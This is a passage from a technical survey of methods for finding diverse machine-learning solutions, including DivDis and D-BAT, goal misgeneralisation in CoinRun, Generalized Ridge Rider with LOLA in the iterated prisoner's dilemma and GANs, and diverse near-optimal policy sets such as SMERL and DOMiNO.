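In Colored MNIST, the designer's choice between candidates depends on which conditions the labelled images come from. Suppose one candidate uses only colour, the other uses only the digit, and $\delta=0.05$. In the test conditions their accuracies are 10% and 75%, so 21 labelled images are enough to choose the digit. On fresh images from the combined training conditions, their accuracies are 85% and 75%, so the designer needs 877 images for the same confidence and will choose colour. The bound still holds, but it applies to accuracy in the training conditions, so collecting more of these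 images only makes the designer more confident in the wrong choice. In CoinRun, the two goals would remain tied however many levels the designer checked if the coin were always at the right.

The bound also fails if the checks influenced the solutions, even if only through the choice of when to stop training. If Parker-Holder and colleagues picked the ninth step on Colored MNIST by looking at test accuracy, 58.4% is a slight overestimate.

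### Training models to disagree

Like Ridge Rider, Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, produces several solutions and then chooses one. But it looks for differences in the models' predictions rather than in the directions their parameters move. It needs unlabelled examples from the new conditions because models that all fit the training data make the same predictions on that data.

DivDis trains one network with several output layers, or heads. Each head learns to predict the training labels, while a second loss term makes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data as independent as possible. This term is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which is zero when one reveals nothing about the other. Lee and colleagues chose it over a simple reward for disagreement because a head that always predicts the opposite of another still uses the same feature. A third, optional term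 discourages heads from giving every unlabelled example the same label.

To choose a head, the designer labels the examples on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head with the most correct answers. This saves a lot of labelling, because labelling an image on which the heads agree doesn't show which is better. If two heads disagree about an image with two possible labels, one of them must be right. If the better head is right in 90% of disagreements, labelling three of them at random would identify it about 97% of the time. The bound above does not apply directly here, because the most disputed examples are not a random sample.

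The main test used photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. All waterbirds in the training images were on water and all landbirds on land, while the unlabelled images included every combination. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations a model handled worst:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Two independently trained networks, best one selected | 36.0% |
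| DivDis, two heads, best one selected | 82.4% |

The second row shows the result of selecting between two ordinary networks instead of using a diversity method. This helped little because both networks had learned much the same thing, so most of the improvement came from making the candidates differ.

DivDis's results on other tasks are more mixed. Many chest X-rays of collapsed lungs come from patients who already have a drain, which a classifier can learn to recognise instead of the disease. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of ranking accuracy, only from 0.717 to 0.737. On a benchmark of celebrity faces, DivDis reached 55.0% worst-group accuracy, while a rival method reached 81.1% when it was tuned with group labels. With tuning on average accuracy alone, the rival fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

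Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a similar method, D-BAT, which trains separate models one after another. The first learns normally. The second has to fit the same labels while predicting the opposite of the first on unlabelled data. For two classes, the penalty on each unlabelled example is

$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to each class. The expression in brackets is the probability that the models disagree if each draws its answer independently.

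D-BAT raised test accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2% on its own version of Colored MNIST. This result isn't comparable with Ridge Rider's 58.4%. D-BAT's version has ten classes, a separate colour for each digit and no random label flips, and D-BAT also had unlabelled images in which the colours were random. Ridge Rider had no images from the new conditions, but it had two training sets, and colour predicted the label more reliably in one than in the other.

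### Why the unlabelled data and the network matter

Pagliardini and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of unlabelled data matters. In one task, each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a car or truck, and in training the digit always predicted the vehicle. D-BAT's best model reached 73.3% accuracy with unlabelled images from the test conditions, and 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks. Ordinary training reached 50%. Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that badly chosen unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut. If those data are easy to tell apart from the training data, the second model can disagree with the first on them without learning any new feature.

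Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested this dependence by varying how often the false cue agreed with the true answer in the unlabelled data. D-BAT did best when the two never agreed, and DivDis did best when they agreed half the time. At other rates of agreement, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

The two losses explain the difference. D-BAT trains its second model to disagree with the first on every unlabelled example. If the first model has learned the false cue, the true rule is therefore the ideal second model only when it contradicts that cue on all of those examples. In a two-dimensional toy problem where the cues agreed half the time, D-BAT's second model was the reverse of its first. DivDis trains its models to make independent predictions, and the true rule meets this condition when the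 cues agree on half of the examples. A designer rarely knows how often the cues agree, since measuring this requires the missing labels.

Benoit and colleagues also prove that differing predictions alone guarantee very little. Suppose the correct labels for two unlabelled images are (1, 1), and a search returns three models that predict (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Any two of them agree on at most one image, so they are a diverse set, yet none gets more than half the labels right. For $n$ images, there can be $2n-1$ models that differ this much from each other without any of them beating random guessing. Diversity methods work in practice because networks tend to learn some rules more readily than others, and the right rule is often among those they learn readily.

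The choice of network therefore matters. Benoit and colleagues compared several architectures and several methods of pretraining, which is training on other data beforehand. The second-best choice scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best, and no choice was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large general image benchmark, predicted these results poorly, and the network with the highest ImageNet score did badly in every case.

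Finding more candidates did not make up for a worse network. On the bird images, D-BAT's best model scored 57.1% whether the search produced two, three, four or five models. With DivDis, the score stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%. Benoit and colleagues assumed that the designer would always pick the best model in the set, so better testing could not have raised these scores.

The best network also depended on the unlabelled data. In a constructed test with D-BAT, two sets of unlabelled images reversed the ranking of two architectures:

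| Unlabelled data | Simple fully connected network | ResNet18, a convolutional image network |
|---|---:|---:|
| First set | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Second set | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The training data were the same in all four cases. Each architecture tended to learn a different false cue first, and D-BAT worked only when the unlabelled data reliably contradicted that cue.

Ridge Rider avoids one of these problems because it needs no unlabelled data. It probably still depends on the network's architecture, which determines the Hessian and therefore which rules have their own ridge. In the small calculation for Colored MNIST, letting both cues share a hidden unit removed the separate digit ridge. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) also tries to avoid needing a separate unlabelled set, while still training models to disagree.

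### Later work on goal misgeneralisation

Researchers can also change the training levels so that the possible goals require different actions before the agent has settled on one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses this approach. A policy's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible return there and the policy's own return, and minimax training tries to minimise the largest regret. An agent that always goes right has high regret on a level where the coin is on the left, so such levels become important even if they are rare. The designer doesn't need to know the false goal beforehand.

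This works only if the agent can train on levels that distinguish the goals and the reward on those levels is reliable. The ACE agent in CoinRun could train on such levels but never received the true reward there. The paper acknowledges that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases, and suggests that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain there. A designer without a reliable reward could still use these levels to compare finished policies, if a person can judge the results.

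An agent may also acquire several goals during training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in one or two stages, with goals defined by pairs of features, then rated how strongly the agents pursued each feature. Agents trained on a wider range of features pursued more goals. But when the two stages shared a feature, agents valued the second stage's new feature much less than when the stages shared none. The repeated feature became stronger and inhibited the new one.

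If the same happens in games like CoinRun, further training may be a poor way to get a policy with a different goal. An agent that has learned to go right might learn little about the coin from new levels where going right still often leads to reward. Starting a separate agent, or giving the existing one a reward that clearly distinguishes seeking the coin from going right, would be a better way to get a policy that seeks the coin.

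## The iterated prisoner's dilemma: when each agent has its own objective

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose repeatedly whether to cooperate or defect. In any single round a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Lorraine and colleagues used the game to test Generalized Ridge Rider, which extends Ridge Rider to agents that each minimise their own loss. The original method applied to the lever game because its two players shared every payoff, so a single loss covered both.

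In this version, a policy has five parameters. They set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Two such policies determine how likely each outcome is to follow each other outcome, so a program can compute player $i$'s expected loss exactly:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=(1-\gamma)\,p_0^{\top}(I-\gamma P)^{-1}\ell_i,$$

where $p_0$ holds the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, $P$ the probabilities of moving between outcomes, and $\ell_i$ the player's loss for each outcome. The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the total into an average per round, which is 1 if both always cooperate and 2 if both always defect.

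An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Two of the game's equilibria matter here. In one, both players always defect. In the other, both play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Typically, a lone defector loses 0 and a lone cooperator loses 3. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat then loses 0 in the first round and 2 in every later one, a discounted average of $2\gamma$ per round. A player who always cooperates loses 1 per round, which is less if $\gamma$ is above one half.

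Both players' objectives are correctly specified in this game. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and a designer who had found both equilibria could choose between them by their losses alone. But ordinary training from random starting points nearly always ends in defection.

### Why training can go in circles

Let $\omega=(\theta_A,\theta_B)$ be the parameters of both players together. In simultaneous gradient descent, each player follows the gradient of its own loss, so the joint update is

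$$\omega\leftarrow\omega-\alpha\hat g,\qquad \hat g=(\nabla_{\theta_A}\mathcal{L}_A,\ \nabla_{\theta_B}\mathcal{L}_B).$$

The derivative of $\hat g$ takes the place of the Hessian, and researchers call it the game Hessian:

$$\hat{\mathcal{H}}=\begin{pmatrix}\partial g_A/\partial\theta_A&\partial g_A/\partial\theta_B\\ \partial g_B/\partial\theta_A&\partial g_B/\partial\theta_B\end{pmatrix},$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two players' parts of $\hat g$.

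If both players have the same loss, the two off-diagonal blocks mirror each other, the matrix is symmetric and all its eigenvalues are real. With two losses, the blocks come from different functions and need not match. (One agent with several rewards avoids this problem if it adds them with fixed weights.)

Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, give a minimal example with losses $xy$ and $-xy$, where the first player controls $x$ and the second $y$. The joint gradient is $(y,-x)$ and the game Hessian is

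$$\hat{\mathcal{H}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$. This matrix turns every vector by a right angle, so there is no real direction that it only stretches and Ridge Rider has no ridge to follow. With infinitely small steps, the parameters circle the equilibrium at the origin forever. With a step size of 0.1 they drift outwards, ending each lap of about 63 steps roughly 37% further away.

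Letcher and colleagues show that every game Hessian splits uniquely into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. When only the symmetric part is present, the game behaves like gradient descent on one underlying function. A game with only the antisymmetric part has a conserved quantity, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum. In the example above, the parameters stay on their circle because this quantity is conserved. Most games have both parts, and their dynamics combine the two behaviors.

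### A learning rule that anticipates the other player

A different learning rule can stop the circling. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, in which each player takes account of how its own policy will affect the other's next learning step. If $V^1$ and $V^2$ are the players' expected returns, player 1 tries to increase

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

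where $\eta$ is the other player's step size. To first order, this gives the update

$$\Delta\theta^1=\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

The first term is an ordinary gradient step of size $\delta$. In the second term, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ shows which changes to the other player's parameters would benefit player 1, and the mixed derivative shows how player 1 can influence the other player's learning to produce those changes.

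In the circling game, the second term pulls the players towards the equilibrium at the origin. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\eta=1$, each LOLA step multiplies their distance from it by about 0.91, whereas each ordinary step multiplies it by about 1.005. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues ran each rule 50 times with exact gradients. Pairs of ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, with an average reward of about −2, while LOLA pairs learned tit-for-tat.

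LOLA also changes which points count as solutions. *COLA (2022)* explains that LOLA models the other player as an ordinary gradient learner, which is wrong when both players use LOLA. LOLA's extra term can be nonzero at a point that is stable under ordinary gradient learning, so LOLA may leave that point. A search over games therefore has to specify the learning rule as well as the losses.

### Boundaries without a saddle

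A simple rotating system, which is a textbook form and not taken from these papers, shows why searching for saddles is not enough. Suppose the players' parameters turn around a centre at a steady rate while their distance $r$ from it changes as

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=r(r^2-\mu).$$

If $\mu$ is positive, paths that start within a distance $\sqrt\mu$ of the centre spiral inwards, and paths that start further away spiral outwards. As $\mu$ falls to zero, the circle separating them shrinks onto the centre, which then becomes unstable. For a turning rate of 1, the eigenvalues at the centre are $-\mu\pm i$, so their real part changes sign as $\mu$ passes through zero. This change of stability, in which a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis, is called a Hopf bifurcation.

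When $\mu=1$, the boundary is a circle of radius 1 on which the parameters keep moving. The only stationary point is the centre, and the parameters return to it after any small displacement. A search that minimised the gradient would therefore stop at the centre and miss the boundary.

Textbooks use "bifurcation" for a change in a system's behaviour as one of its settings, here $\mu$, varies. Lorraine and colleagues also use the word for boundaries in the players' parameter space, such as the circle in this example.

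*Using Bifurcations for Diversity in Differentiable Games*, the workshop paper by Lorraine, Parker-Holder and colleagues that preceded Generalized Ridge Rider, introduces its own example, a mix of two small games. In matching pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The other game is a simplified prisoner's dilemma with one adjustable probability per player. The prisoner's dilemma has a weight of 0.25 and matching pennies 0.75. The mixed game has one solution where both players cooperate and another where both choose at random. Simultaneous gradient descent always reached the first, because the second has imaginary eigenvalues and is unstable under that rule. LOLA could reach either. There is no saddle near the boundary between the two solutions, so Ridge Rider's usual starting point would not lead to both.

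### Measuring how fast training paths separate

Generalized Ridge Rider looks for such boundaries by measuring how quickly two nearby training runs move apart. Let $J_j$ be the matrix of derivatives of the $j$-th update with respect to the parameters before it. For simultaneous gradient descent this is $I-\alpha\hat{\mathcal{H}}$, evaluated at that point of the run. The truncated Lyapunov exponent for a starting point $\omega_0$ and a displacement $d$ of length 1 is

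$$\hat\lambda_k(\omega_0,d)=\frac1k\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\log\left(d^{\top}J_j^{\top}J_jd\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the squared length of the displacement after one step, so a positive logarithm means the step stretched the displacement. A textbook Lyapunov exponent tracks the displacement as its direction changes, but this formula uses the same $d$ at every step. Lorraine and colleagues found the boundary most clearly when they re-estimated the direction of greatest stretching at each step, though this took the most computation.

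The saddle in the earlier two-parameter example had a steepest curvature of −4, so with a step size of 0.1, each update stretched a displacement in that direction by a factor of 1.4. The usual exponent is $\log1.4\approx0.34$, and the squared version above gives twice that. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems (2026)* gives the rule that a perturbation of size $\delta$ reaches size 1 after about $\log(1/\delta)$ divided by the usual exponent. Two runs 0.01 apart would therefore be about 1 apart after 14 steps if the stretching stayed constant. At a saddle of a single loss, with a small enough step size, runs separate fastest along the steepest ridge, so the new criterion agrees with the old one.

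An exponent computed over an infinitely long run would be useless for the search. The steps near the solution eventually dominate the average, so all runs that end at the same solution have the same exponent, and the search has no slope to follow towards a boundary. A very short run can also miss the boundary. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma, one step did not reveal it, but a moderate number such as ten did.

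The exponent can be positive even where there is no boundary between solutions. In the circling game with a step size of 0.1, the exponent is about 0.01 everywhere and in every direction, although the game has only one equilibrium. Generalized Ridge Rider therefore looks for places where the exponent is unusually large.

The step size can also lead this search to the wrong point. The earlier two-parameter loss had a deep minimum with a curvature of 28. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent overshoots there and multiplies a small error by −1.8 at each step. The one-step exponent is therefore 1.18, compared with 0.67 at the saddle-like starting point, so the search would select the minimum. With a step size of 0.01, the minimum attracts nearby runs and the saddle-like point has the higher exponent. Lorraine and colleagues observed a related problem in the mixed game, where too large a step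 left the players circling a solution and made the method hard to apply.

### From one starting point to several branches

The search begins with gradient ascent on the largest exponent over all directions $d$. For a single step, that exponent is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of $J^{\top}J$. This matrix is symmetric even when $J$ is not, so the most-stretched direction is always real. For longer runs, Lorraine and colleagues average $J_j^{\top}J_j$ over the steps or use other bounds.

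From the starting point, the search moves both ways along each separating direction. The right distance is unclear, because a small step may not cross the boundary and a large one may skip interesting regions. Lorraine and colleagues tried one step scaled by the exponent, and a series of small steps that ends when the direction's alignment with the joint gradient flips. An optimiser, simultaneous gradient descent or LOLA, then completes each branch. If it stops at a point where $J$ still has eigenvalues larger than 1, the search can branch again, because nearby runs would keep moving away.

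A starting point that separates runs in one direction may give only two different branches. To separate them in several directions, Lorraine and colleagues considered maximising either the sum or the minimum of several exponents, with the directions at right angles to each other. The following numbers are an illustration:

| Starting point | Exponents in three directions | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---:|---:|
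| A | 2.0, −0.1, −0.2 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Maximising the sum selects A, where runs separate very fast in one direction but come back together in the other two, while maximising the minimum selects B, where runs separate in all three. The same happened in the full prisoner's dilemma, which has ten parameters for the two players. When the sum of the ten exponents was maximised, runs still converged slowly in some directions. Maximising the minimum produced a starting point from which runs separated in all ten.

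Several branches can end at the same equilibrium, so separation in ten directions does not mean ten different solutions. In the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, maximising only the largest exponent over one step was enough.

### Cooperation and defection from the same start

Lorraine and colleagues compared Generalized Ridge Rider with ordinary random restarts. They allowed 20 restarts because ten directions, followed both ways, give at most 20 branches. The table shows the lowest and highest loss that player 1 reached:

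| Search | Lowest loss | Highest loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Generalized Ridge Rider, then gradient descent | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| Generalized Ridge Rider, then LOLA | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 20 random starts, gradient descent | 1.997 | 1.998 |
| 20 random starts, LOLA | 1.000 | 1.396 |
| One random start, branching without tuning the exponent | 2.000 | 2.000 |

The method found both cooperation and defection, whether it used gradient descent or LOLA. Random restarts found only defection with gradient descent, and stayed at or near cooperation with LOLA. The gradient-descent results in the last row show that branching from an arbitrary point is not enough to find both.

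However, the experiment doesn't show that finding the right start requires Lyapunov exponents. In their earlier workshop paper, Lorraine and colleagues branched from a saddle found with the original Ridge Rider's search, and the losses again ranged from 1.000 to 2.000. The later comparison doesn't include this method, so the full prisoner's dilemma provides no evidence that the exponent works better than a saddle search. The case for the exponent comes from the mixed game, which had no suitable saddle.

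The two ordinary optimisers also cover both outcomes, since twenty runs of gradient descent and twenty of LOLA include losses near 2 and of 1. That would take more runs than Generalized Ridge Rider, which also uses computation to tune its starting point. The advantage of Generalized Ridge Rider here is that it finds both equilibria with one optimiser, so the designer does not need to know which optimiser favours which outcome.

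After mutual defection, policies from random LOLA runs cooperated with probabilities from 0 to 0.947, compared with 0.005 to 0.103 for policies from Generalized Ridge Rider with LOLA. The random runs varied more in this respect, even though their losses were closer together. The published ranges cover each probability separately, so they don't show which combinations occurred. A loss of 1.000 could come from tit-for-tat or from two players who always cooperate, but only tit-for-tat would protect a player against a partner who starts to defect.

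### Finding ridges with less computation

The same mathematics also reduces the computation the original Ridge Rider needs. The power method finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, so if a Hessian has eigenvalues 20 and −1, it finds 20 and misses the ridge, which is the direction with eigenvalue −1. With a step size of 0.05, the matrix $I-\alpha\mathcal{H}$ has eigenvalues 0 and 1.05, so the power method applied to this matrix finds the ridge. If the step size is small enough, this always finds the direction of most negative curvature.

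Lorraine and colleagues used this version to repeat Parker-Holder and colleagues' MNIST test, in which a network learns by following estimated ridges:

| Hessian-vector products | New estimate | Original estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 19% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 89% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 93% | 91% |

The original procedure repeatedly re-estimates the most negative eigenvalue as well as its eigenvector, and the new version avoids this. The change helps most when computation is limited. With 100,000 products, the new version came within two points of what the original reached with a million. Neither is a practical way to train a classifier, since ordinary gradient descent easily brings this network to 100% accuracy on the training images. The new version also favours the steepest ridges, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding gentle ridges in the middle of the spectrum.

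### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a game between a generator network, which produces artificial data, and a discriminator network, which learns to distinguish that data from real data. Generators often reproduce only some of the kinds of data in the training set. Several generators that each reproduce different kinds could together cover more of the set, so GANs are a natural use for a diverse search.

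Lorraine and colleagues trained GANs on a mixture of Gaussian distributions, a simple data set with several separate clusters. They tried three scales for the initial weights and two step sizes, with ten restarts for each combination. From each start they branched in the top five directions, trained five GANs for 10,000 updates each, and measured the log-probability of samples under the combined ensemble. Values closer to zero are better:

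| Initial scale | Step size | Average exponent | Average ensemble log-probability |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.952 | −16,342 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 6.485 | −13,691 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.053 | −46,659 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.849 | −12,321 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.571 | −10,846 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −0.012 | −23,459 |

For each step size, the scale with the highest exponent gave the best ensemble. Computing an exponent took fewer than 1,000 evaluations of both players' gradients, compared with about 50,000 for training an ensemble, so exponents could be used to screen starting points with much less computation. But the relationship doesn't hold across step sizes. The smaller step with an exponent of 0.849 gave a better ensemble than the larger step with an exponent of 6.485.

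The initial scale may also explain the pattern, since networks whose weights start at a sensible scale could train better whether or not the branches differ. The members of the best ensemble probably did cover different parts of the data, because its best single GAN scored −12,861, worse than the ensemble's −10,846. But an ensemble of five independently started GANs might have shown the same benefit, and the published comparison doesn't include one. The experiment also tested only part of the search, because it calculated exponents at given starting points but didn't use them to tune those points.

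### Obstacles to larger games

Lorraine's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2023), repeats the prisoner's dilemma, MNIST and GAN results without adding a larger test. The original paper's conclusion that a large exponent "aligns" with good regions for branching in GANs becomes "may align" in the thesis. The thesis also describes scaling to GANs as challenging, especially when the exponent has to be optimised. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to apply Generalized Ridge Rider to a larger game. Work on methods related to LOLA has continued, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends the idea to language models.

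The prisoner's dilemma experiment used exact returns. One obstacle to using the method in most other games is that agents would have to estimate their losses and second derivatives from play, which introduces noise. Lorraine notes that the method has no guarantees when the updates are random, when the optimiser doesn't converge, or when a solution lies at infinite parameter values. The last case may apply even to the prisoner's dilemma, because a policy that always cooperates or always defects needs infinite parameters if the usual sigmoid function produces the probabilities.

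The exponent may also be less informative for large networks. *The Butterfly Effect (2025)* reports that training is highly sensitive to the initial weights even with a single loss. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks (2025)* found that training was most efficient near the learning rate at which every tested start had a positive exponent. Rapid separation is then common, but the networks may still behave the same way, because they may differ only in the order of their hidden units. *The Butterfly Effect* therefore compares what the networks do and allows for reordered units, while Generalized Ridge Rider measures only how far apart the parameters move.

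The method has no rule for choosing between equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer the cooperative equilibrium, but in other games one equilibrium may favour player A and another may favour player B. Each branch contains a policy for each player, and a designer who controls only one player can't make the other use the policy from the same branch. Cross-play between branches would show what happens when the players choose different branches, but Lorraine and colleagues did not test this.

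## Sets of different policies that all perform well

Ridge Rider separates solutions by the direction their parameters move in, but different directions can lead to the same behaviour. Several other methods measure behaviour directly. They train a set of policies, reward each one for behaving differently from the rest, and require all of them to do well at the task. Most of the experiments use simulated robots that stand, walk or run, where two policies can earn nearly the same reward with visibly different movements.

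### What a looser threshold buys

These methods solve versions of one problem:

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\ \mathrm{Diversity}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\quad\text{such that}\quad v(\pi_i)\ge\alpha v^*\ \text{for every }i,$$

where $v(\pi)$ is the average reward per step that a policy earns and $v^*$ is the best achievable average. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the step size of earlier sections. With $\alpha=0.9$, every policy in the set has to earn at least 90% of the best reward. This requirement is the near-optimality constraint.

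To compare behaviour, the designer picks a list of measurable features $\phi(s,a)$, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. A policy's successor features, in the version that matters here, are the long-run averages of these measurements while the policy is in control:

$$\psi^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\,\phi(s,a).$$

If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, $w\cdot\phi$, then the policy's average reward is $w\cdot\psi^\pi$. Measuring $\psi^\pi$ once is therefore enough to compute the policy's average reward for any $w$.

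One measure of diversity adds up each policy's squared distance from its nearest neighbour in the set:

$$D=\tfrac12\sum_i\min_{j\ne i}\|\psi^i-\psi^j\|^2.$$

Using the nearest neighbour prevents a set from scoring well with two tight clusters of near-copies far apart.

As an illustration, suppose a two-legged robot can learn only six gaits, the training reward is speed, and the two features are the fractions of time that each foot is on the ground:

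| Gait | Left foot | Right foot | Speed score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Even walk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Walk favouring the left leg | 0.7 | 0.3 | 95 |
| Walk favouring the right leg | 0.3 | 0.7 | 94 |
| Hop on the left leg | 0.8 | 0 | 80 |
| Hop on the right leg | 0 | 0.8 | 78 |
| Crawl on the knees | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The search keeps the fastest gait and chooses two more to make $D$ as large as possible. Suppose also that the designer really wanted to spare the left leg, so that the true score is the speed score minus 100 times the fraction of time on the left foot:

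| $\alpha$ | Most diverse set of three | $D$ | Lowest speed score | Best true score in the set |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | The three walks | 0.12 | 94 | 64 |
| 0.75 | Even walk and both hops | 0.51 | 78 | 78 |
| 0.5 | Even walk, one hop and the crawl | 0.59 | 50 | 78 or 50 |

Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.75 more than quadruples the diversity and adds the gait the designer wants. Lowering it again adds little diversity and loses that gait half the time. A looser constraint admits more policies, but the set stays the same size, so the crawl replaces one of the two hops. The hops tie, so either is equally likely to be replaced.

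### Training one policy after another

Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, built their set one policy at a time. The first policy learns from the task reward $r_e$ alone, and its average reward becomes the estimate of $v^*$. The program then measures its successor features and uses them to define a diversity reward for the second policy. Each later policy starts from fresh parameters and gets a diversity reward based on all the policies before it:

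$$r_d(s)=\min_k\{-\psi^k\cdot\phi(s)\}.$$

This reward is low in states whose features resemble those typical of an earlier policy, and the minimum selects the earlier policy that the state resembles most. Zahavy and colleagues also tried averaging over all earlier policies, but two policies with opposite features cancel out in the average, so a third can copy either one without penalty.

While a policy trains, it receives a mixture of the two rewards:

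$$r=\sigma(\lambda)\,r_e+\big(1-\sigma(\lambda)\big)\,r_d,$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the adjustable number $\lambda$ into the range from 0 to 1. When the policy's task reward falls below $\alpha v^*$, the program raises $\lambda$, which puts more weight on the task. When the policy is safely above the threshold, $\lambda$ falls and diversity counts for more. (One sentence in the paper has the effect of a falling $\lambda$ the wrong way round, but the formulas are right.)

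With $\alpha=0.9$, eight policies and a million training steps per policy, the method found several ways for a simulated two-legged walker to stand. Some policies stood on both legs, some stood on one leg with the other raised forwards or backwards, and some spread their legs or stamped. In the walking task, some policies lifted their knees high and others kept one leg up. All but one of the policies in the two walker tasks met the 90% threshold. A simulated dog learned several ways of standing on three legs, while repeated training without the diversity reward produced a dog that stood on four legs every time.

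The dog result supports Parker-Holder and colleagues' claim that ordinary restarts tend to find the same type of solution. But Zahavy and colleagues judged diversity only by eye and ran each setting once. They argue that no single number should measure diversity. That is reasonable, but it makes the size of the improvement hard to assess.

They also examined two older ways of encouraging variety. The first trains a set of policies to do well under the worst possible reward. In theory, a single policy can be enough. In the gait example, the crawl alone would do, because its features are zero, so no choice of weights can give it a negative score. In practice, the method stopped finding new ways to stand after about three policies. The second rewards policies for being easy to tell apart, but this can already be true of two nearly identical gaits, so training may settle on such gaits.

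Zahavy and colleagues describe a use for diverse sets of policies that is close to Ridge Rider's original purpose. An engineer who wants a robot to walk in a certain way typically trains a policy, dislikes the result, adjusts the reward and tries again. With a diverse set, the engineer could choose from several walks at each attempt.

### Switching policies after a change

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, tested whether a set helps when something goes wrong after training. Their method, SMERL, trains a single network that receives a policy number $z$ as an extra input, so that one network holds five policies. A second network, the discriminator, looks at a state and guesses which policy produced it. The reward is

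$$r+c\,\mathbb{1}\big[R\ge R^*-\varepsilon\big]\big(\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the right policy, $p(z)$ is one fifth, and $c$ is a fixed weight. If the discriminator is certain and right, the last bracket is $\log5\approx1.61$. If it can only guess, the bracket is zero. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ switches this bonus on only when the policy's return $R$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the return $R^*$ of an ordinary agent trained beforehand.

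Kumar and colleagues trained three simulated robots in unchanged conditions. They then put an obstacle in the way, pushed on a joint for a few time steps, or switched off some of the motors. Each of the five policies ran once in the changed conditions, and the program kept the one with the highest return.

The returns of a one-legged hopping robot show why the choice can matter. All five of its policies earned at least 92% of the best return in training. The table compares policy 1, the best in training, with policy 5:

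| Force on the joint | Policy 1 | Policy 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 663.9 | 630.8 |
| 50 | 667.5 | 632.1 |
| 70 | 376.3 | 630.0 |
| 90 | 191.0 | 635.2 |

A designer who kept only the policy with the best training return would have lost more than two thirds of that return under the strongest push, whereas policy 5's return barely fell. These figures come from a single training run. Having several policies to choose from did not always help. When a simulated cheetah faced obstacles, the same policy was best at every obstacle height.

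Averaged over three training runs, SMERL was at least as robust as a single ordinary policy in all nine combinations of robot and change, although every method failed on most tests when the change was large. Part of the benefit came from having five attempts, since five policies trained without a diversity bonus also beat a single policy in eight of the nine combinations. SMERL improved on those five policies. Kumar and colleagues chose SMERL's settings using one of the obstacle tests, which gives it some advantage on the cheetah.

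Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, combined SMERL's single network with successor features. DOMiNO trains ten policies together. The first learns only from the task reward and sets the threshold. The others also get a reward for moving away from their nearest neighbour $j$:

$$r_d^i(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi^i-\psi^j).$$

In a second version, the designer sets a target distance $\ell_0$, and the program multiplies this reward by $1-(\ell_i/\ell_0)^3$, where $\ell_i$ is the distance from policy $i$ to its nearest neighbour. At half the target distance, a policy gets 88% of the original reward. At the target distance it gets none, and beyond it the reward changes sign and draws the policies back together. The target keeps the policies from giving up task reward for more variety than the designer asked for.

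| | SMERL | DOMiNO |
|---|---|---|
| Policies in the set | 5 | 10 |
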